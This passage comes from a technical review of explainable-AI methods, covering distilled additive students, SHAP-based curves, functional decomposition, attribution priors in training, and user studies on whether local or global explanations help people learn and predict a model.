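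In one test, Tan and colleagues added 1 to the number of rented bicycles in the training data whenever humidity was between 55 and 65, then trained a new teacher on the changed data. The student's humidity curve showed a matching bump. In another test, they checked a credit-risk model for 16 features that should each move its output steadily in one direction. The curves showed that the time since the most recent account was opened had the opposite effect from the one expected. When they changed this feature directly, 70% of the teacher's predictions moved in the unexpected direction.

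They also built curves by averaging the SHAP values of all samples with the same feature value. The table gives the root mean squared error between the predictions from each set of curves and the teacher's outputs.

| Dataset | Additive student (smooth curves) | Averaged SHAP | Partial dependence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Loan scores | 1.71 | 4.83 | 3.85 |
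| Magic | 1.75 | 2.15 | 3.17 |
| Pneumonia | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Credit risk (FICO) | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The student was closest to the teacher on every dataset, and by a wide margin on the loan scores. With independent features, an additive student and averaged SHAP values should give the same curves, so the differences probably come mostly from features that depend on each other. When they do, fitting the student's curves can capture part of an interaction, while averaged SHAP values aren't chosen to give the best overall prediction.

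Averaging also removes most of the information in the individual SHAP values. On the bicycle data, the sum of each sample's own SHAP values predicted the true number of rentals with an error of 0.37, about the same as the teacher's 0.38, while the averaged curves had an error of 1.02. The individual values are this accurate because they add up to the teacher's prediction, so calculating them requires running the teacher on each new sample.

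An additive student can miss interactions entirely. When Tan and colleagues added the term x1·x2 to a function with known curves, the student's curve for feature 2 did not change, because the term averages to zero over x1. Other interactions do alter the curves. The term |x3|^(2·|x4|) averages to 1/(2·|x4| + 1) over x3, which peaks at x4 = 0, and this peak appeared in the curve for feature 4. A feature with a flat curve may therefore still have an effect, and a curve that isn't flat may include part of an interaction.

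### The cost of a complete description

On the bicycle data, adding terms for pairs of features reduced the student's error in predicting rentals from 0.98 to 0.60, which closed more than half of the gap to the teacher. One important pair was time of day and whether it was a working day. On working days, demand peaks at 7–9 a.m. and 5–7 p.m., but at weekends it peaks around midday. This pattern also depends on temperature, so pairs alone are not enough. *Beyond feature attribution* (2026) likewise argues for separating each feature's independent contribution from pure interactions.

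The full functional decomposition includes interactions of every size and splits the toy teacher into x1 and 2·x2·x3. Its components give consistent contributions and add up for any combination of values. If every component containing a feature is zero on the extended support, the feature has no effect there.

The problem is that d features can have up to 2^d components, which is 1,024 for ten features and 1,048,576 for twenty. For twenty features, keeping only components that involve at most two features leaves 211, including the constant, and allowing three leaves 1,351. A teacher may also use very few of the possible components. The earlier teacher that adds up products of neighbouring features, x1·x2 + x2·x3 + … + x19·x20, has only 19, but someone has to identify them.

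Bordt and von Luxburg tested how well interactions among many features can be measured. They used a k-dimensional checkerboard function, which outputs 0 or 1 in alternating cells. Apart from a constant, its decomposition has a single component, an interaction among all k features. They estimated the decomposition over ten features, using between 100 and 1,000,000 samples for each average.

With few samples, the estimates contained smaller interactions that the function does not have. For the three-way checkerboard, these disappeared with enough samples, and the estimate became precise. For the seven-way checkerboard, Bordt and von Luxburg could reliably detect the interaction, but estimating it precisely would have required an impractical number of samples. One reason is that a component is a sum of averages with alternating signs. A three-way component combines seven estimated averages,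 and a seven-way component combines 127. If their errors were independent and equally large, the seven-way component would need about 18 times as many samples for the same precision.

Estimated components always add up to the model's output at the sample where they were calculated, even if they are wrong, because their errors cancel in the sum. Checking the total therefore doesn't show whether the components are right. A better test is to add up components taken from different samples to match a new combination of feature values, then compare the sum with the model's output for that combination.

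*Regional Explanations* (2026) divides the input space into regions and gives each sample the feature importance of its region, a compromise between one attribution per sample and one for the whole dataset. The toy teacher shows why this can help. It equals x1 + 2·x2 where feature 3 is 1 and x1 − 2·x2 where feature 3 is −1. Both expressions are additive, so one curve per feature in each region would describe the teacher completely. Importance scores for each region would not, because feature 2 has the same score in both regions but opposite effects.

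The next table compares the methods on the six requirements. A dash means the method gives only one score per feature, with no contributions for particular values.

| Method | Same inputs, same contribution | Adds up for new combinations | Direction and shape | Separate interactions | Zero means no effect | Possible use in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean absolute SHAP | – | no | no | no | only on shuffled data | penalty in the loss |
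| Permutation importance | – | no | no | no | yes, with the teacher's outputs as labels | penalty in the loss |
| SAGE | – | no | no | no | as defined, but not as usually calculated | penalty in the loss |
| SHAP dependence plot | no | no | yes | visible as spread | only on shuffled data | averaged curves as targets |
| Distilled additive student | yes | only if the teacher is additive | yes | no, unless it has terms for groups | no | is already a student |
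| Full decomposition | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | one part per component |

KED's teacher meets the first two requirements at the level of groups, but does not separate the effects of features within a group. The full decomposition is the only method in the table that meets all six requirements, but it can be as complicated as the teacher itself when the teacher has many interactions.

### Training on dataset-level statements

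An attribution prior is a penalty that rewards a model during training if its attributions have some desired property. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, use the loss

loss = prediction error + λ · Ω(attributions)

where Ω is the penalty and λ its weight. The attributions come from expected gradients, which average integrated gradients over many baselines from the training data:

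EGᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α·(x − x′)

Here x′ is a random training sample and α is a random number between 0 and 1. For the toy teacher, the result equals the SHAP values. During training, one random baseline per sample is enough, because the errors average out over many steps.

Two of their penalties apply to dataset-level scores, the mean absolute attribution φ̄ᵢ of each feature. In the first, the task was to predict how cancer cells from leukaemia patients respond to drugs, based on the activity of their genes. The penalty was

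Ω = Σ wᵢⱼ · (φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ)²

where wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between genes i and j in a biological database. It pushes the model to treat related genes as similarly important. The model predicted drug responses significantly better than a network without the penalty. With a randomized gene network, the advantage disappeared, so the benefit came from the content of the statement and not just from having a penalty.

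The second penalty is lower when a model's attributions are concentrated on a few features. Erion and colleagues tested it on predicting whether patients would survive for ten years, with only 100 patients for training and 100 for tuning. Over 200 repetitions with different patients, models trained with this penalty predicted survival more accurately than models trained with the standard penalties for using many features.

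A third penalty applies to single images and makes the attributions of neighbouring pixels similar. It made the model less sensitive to noise but reduced its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 93% to 85%. A weaker penalty kept accuracy within one percentage point of the original and still made the model somewhat more robust. Giving attributions a desirable property can therefore reduce accuracy.

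These statements came from a biological database and from general preferences, so the results do not show that a teacher's dataset-level attributions would help a student. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) gets its prior from models instead. In federated learning, several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Here, the participants send reduced versions of their attributions to a server, which takes the median for each feature to form a "global explanation prior". The median limits the influence of unusual participants, but like an average it can hide interactions. For feature 2 of the toy teacher, half of the SHAP values are +1 and half are −1, so a median can't represent them.

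The same kind of penalty could push a student's mean absolute attributions towards its teacher's. For the toy teacher, the target would be (1, 1, 1), and the additive model g would match it exactly. But g has a mean squared error of 6 as a copy of the teacher, worse than the error of 5 from always predicting the average. Matching the SAGE values or the permutation importance could be even worse, since h has an error of 8 and k an error of 12. The student would have to learn the interaction from the teacher's predictions, and the scores could at most help it choose between functions that fit those predictions equally well.

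Component functions would be more useful targets, because they remain correct for new combinations of values. Components can overlap, unlike KED's groups, so 19 parts that each receive two neighbouring features could copy the teacher that sums the products of neighbouring features. As with SHAP values, the teacher and student would have to use the same background data.

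## People learning a model from local and global explanations

People learn a model from dozens of examples instead of thousands, and they have to remember what they learned, so a short description of the whole model might help them more than a series of explanations of single predictions. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) points out that local explanations leave users to infer the broader patterns themselves.

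### Editing reviews to lower a classifier's confidence

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi et al., 2021) compared local and global explanations in an experiment with 173 crowdworkers. The task was to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People get only about 60% right, so they probably have few firm ideas that could interfere with learning how a model does it. The language model BERT, the teacher in the main experiment, got 89.8% right.

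Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews. A training review had three steps:

1. The participant guessed whether the model had classified the review as genuine or fake.
2. The participant saw the model's answer and its confidence. Everyone outside the control group also saw the review with important words highlighted.
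3. The participant had three minutes to edit the review so that the model's confidence fell, without changing what the review said about the stay. The confidence and the highlights updated after each edit.

Test reviews worked the same way but had no highlights. Participants made 7.5 edits per review on average, so each saw the model's output for about 225 different texts.

Two groups saw local explanations, one from LIME and the other from integrated gradients. For the global explanation, Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT's answers on about 13,700 other hotel reviews. A linear model gives each word one weight, which is the same in every review. One group saw highlights showing these weights. Another group saw the same highlights and, during training, a list of the 20 words with the largest weights for each class.

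| Explanation during training | Correct guesses (%) | Drop in confidence at test (points) | Answers flipped at test (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.1 | 9.2 | 12.4 |
| LIME | 56.4 | 6.1 | 7.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6 | 10.4 | 13.6 |
| Word weights of the linear imitation | 60.5 | 14.9 | 21.3 |
| Word weights and list of 40 words | 55.7 | 23.6 | 31.6 |

Only the group with the list clearly did better than the control group at test. It lowered BERT's confidence by 14.3 points more (95% interval 8.7 to 19.9). The word weights alone added 5.0 points (95% interval −0.7 to 10.7), a gain that could be due to chance.

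Participants paid attention to the local explanations but learned little from them that they could apply to new reviews. In the LIME group, 67% of first substitutions replaced one of the most strongly highlighted words, the highest share of any group, but editing those words did little to BERT's confidence. Integrated gradients helped during training, when participants lowered the confidence by 16.5 points, compared with 10.7 in the control group. This advantage disappeared once the highlights were removed.

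The group with the list also had more information than the others, including words it could add to a review. A fairer comparison would give another group a list of the 40 words with the highest average LIME scores over many reviews. The LIME group and the group with word weights are easier to compare, because both saw only highlights. The group with word weights lowered BERT's confidence by 8.8 points more than the LIME group at test, but Arora and colleagues do not report whether this difference is significant.

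No explanation made people better at guessing BERT's answers. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few associations without knowing how the model combines them. Knowing one word that matters is enough to edit a review, but guessing the model's answer requires weighing all the words against each other. A second experiment supports this. It used a simple linear classifier, which the word weights described almost completely. Participants who saw the weights guessed 54.5% of its answers correctly, compared with 53.1% for the control group. People can therefore fail to predict a model even when the explanation is accurate and gives each word the same weight everywhere.

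### Useful rules from an inaccurate imitation

The linear imitation agreed with BERT on 88.2% of the additional hotel reviews, so it gave the wrong answer for about one in eight. Even perfect agreement would not prove that it described BERT correctly. Suppose a model classifies a review as fake when

f = x1 + 3·x2 + x2·x3

is positive, and each feature is +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of the others. The closest linear imitation is x1 + 3·x2. Both formulas are positive exactly when feature 2 is 1, so the imitation and the model agree on all eight inputs.

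Someone who studies the imitation correctly learns that changing feature 2 from 1 to −1 always makes a review look genuine. But they also wrongly learn that this change lowers the score by 6, when it actually lowers the model's score by 8 or 4, depending on feature 3. The imitation also gives feature 3 no effect, although changing it moves the model's score by 2.

This hardly matters to someone who only wants to lower the model's confidence, but it would matter a great deal if feature 3 were an applicant's sex and someone wanted to check that a bank's model ignored it. The editing experiment therefore shows that people learned rules that work on BERT, but it doesn't show that they understood how BERT uses words.

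### Predicting a model's answers

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether five kinds of local explanation help people predict a model's outputs. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Another used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

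In the first of two tests, participants studied 16 examples with the model's answers and then predicted its answers for new inputs. They then studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the second test, they saw an input with the model's answer and predicted its answer for an altered version, first without and then with an explanation of the original. Hase and Bansal chose the inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, so participants could not succeed by giving the true answer.

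Besides LIME, the study tested three other kinds of explanation. Anchor gives a rule under which the model's answer almost always stays the same. Prototype explanations show a similar known example, and decision-boundary explanations show a series of edits that would flip the answer. The composite combines all four. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, over both tests.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records |
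| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 |

Before seeing the explanations, participants averaged 62.7% on film reviews and 70.7% on census records. Only LIME's gain on census records was significant, with a margin of plus or minus 8.8 points. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, the only significant gain was 9.5 points for prototypes on altered inputs. These are two significant results in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. Each figure in the table comes from about four people on average.

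If LIME does work better on census records, this may be because every record has the same features. A person who reads 16 explanations can see the effect of education many times, whereas a particular word may occur in only one of 16 reviews. More examples would help, but some participants already struggled to remember what they had learned from 16.

Pruthi and colleagues repeated their experiment with people in place of machine students. Each of 30 crowdworkers saw 60 film reviews. They could learn from highlighted words in 40 of the reviews, then had to predict the model's answers for the other 20 without highlights. Average accuracy was 68% in the group that had seen LIME highlights, 69% in the attention group and 75% in the group with random highlights. No difference was statistically significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.14.

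With about ten people in each group, this experiment had little chance of detecting a realistic effect. Judging by the p-values, two groups would have had to differ by roughly 8 to 15 points for the difference to be detected, but for the machine students, attention highlights never beat random ones by more than 3.3 points. The result is therefore no evidence that random highlights are better, and only weak evidence that the other highlights are useless.

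Prior knowledge is another problem with film reviews. Most people can tell whether a review is positive, so they may give their own opinion instead of predicting the model's answer. Pruthi and colleagues therefore selected reviews so that the model was wrong on half of them. Someone who judged every review correctly would match the model only half of the time. The participants did better than that, perhaps because they learned something about the model or because they misjudged some of the same reviews as the model. A test before the training would have helped to separate these possibilities.

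Poor explanations can also hinder learning. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments in which 1,150 crowdworkers learned to predict image classifiers' outputs from three sessions of five examples each. Those shown uninformative explanations predicted the outputs less accurately than those shown none.

### Overrating one's own understanding

In Hase and Bansal's study, participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. They gave LIME and the composite the highest ratings, but the ratings did not predict who would answer correctly. A person can therefore find an explanation convincing without learning much from it.

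People tend to think they understand something, such as how a bicycle works, until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the "illusion of explanatory depth". *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) studied this illusion using SHAP explanations of a random forest that estimated from seven features whether a borrower would default. The participants were 40 people supervised by a moderator and 107 unsupervised crowdworkers.

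Participants explored a table of 16 loan requests, where the colour of each cell showed the SHAP value of that feature. They could load other requests and try invented ones. Then they wrote how the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions and saw their results. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 along the way.

| Rating given after | Supervised participants | Crowdworkers |
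| --- | --- | --- |
| seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The supervised participants got 2.85 of the eight questions right on average, and the crowdworkers got 2.66. Guessing would give about 1.9. The crowdworkers ended up less sure of their understanding than before they saw any SHAP values.

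Six participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments show how the one-to-many problem affects people. One looked for rules "that always apply". Another decided that credit history affected the prediction regardless of the other features, then loaded more requests and found an exception. All six noticed that features interact, but they often misjudged how much. Some asked for groups of similar requests in which the same feature values have consistent effects, which resembles explaining each region of the input space separately.

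No group in this study saw a global explanation, so it is unclear whether one would have reduced the overconfidence. Chromik and colleagues also did not test people before showing them the SHAP values, so the scores do not show how much people learned from them. Part of the final drop in the ratings may be a reaction to a low score on a hard test.

### Judging one decision or learning the model

Later studies suggest that which kind of explanation is better depends on what a person needs to do. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts what explanations should offer under the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. Some found global SHAP completely unhelpful for understanding a decision about one person, while most found local SHAP helpful to some degree.

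Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed data from 242 people who decided on loan or job applications with advice from an AI system. When the advice was right, the odds of a correct decision were 1.46 times as high with local explanations as with "model-centric" ones. When the advice was wrong and the system reported low confidence, local explanations made people who enjoy analytical thinking more likely to copy the mistake and others less likely. This last finding comes from only 133 decisions.

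In the loan study, the model-centric explanations were Anchor rules, which also explain single predictions, so only the job study compared local explanations with global ones. Participants in both studies could look at the explanations while they decided, so the results show which explanations helped with the decision at hand but give little evidence of what people would have remembered for later decisions.

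The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports mixed results from earlier user studies on adding global explanations to local ones. Global explanations helped people understand the model and kept them from trusting it too much in some studies, but only added work in others. They tended to help when people had to use data to judge a prediction, such as the risk that an offender will commit another crime, and made no difference when people could check the answer by reading a text.

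Other recent experiments did not measure learning. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that people felt they understood a chart better when it came with text written by a language model, by about the same amount for local and global charts. Given the results of Chromik and colleagues, such ratings are weak evidence of understanding. In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (2026), Collaris, Liang and colleagues asked 546 people questions about charts of SHAP values for single house-price predictions. Plain bar charts worked as well as more elaborate waterfall charts. The questions tested whether people could read the chart, not whether they could predict the price of another house.

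Experiments with people are expensive, so the samples are small and the training is short. Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can bypass the explanations. If a language model can work out the teacher's answers without the explanation, we can't tell from its answers whether a person would have needed it.
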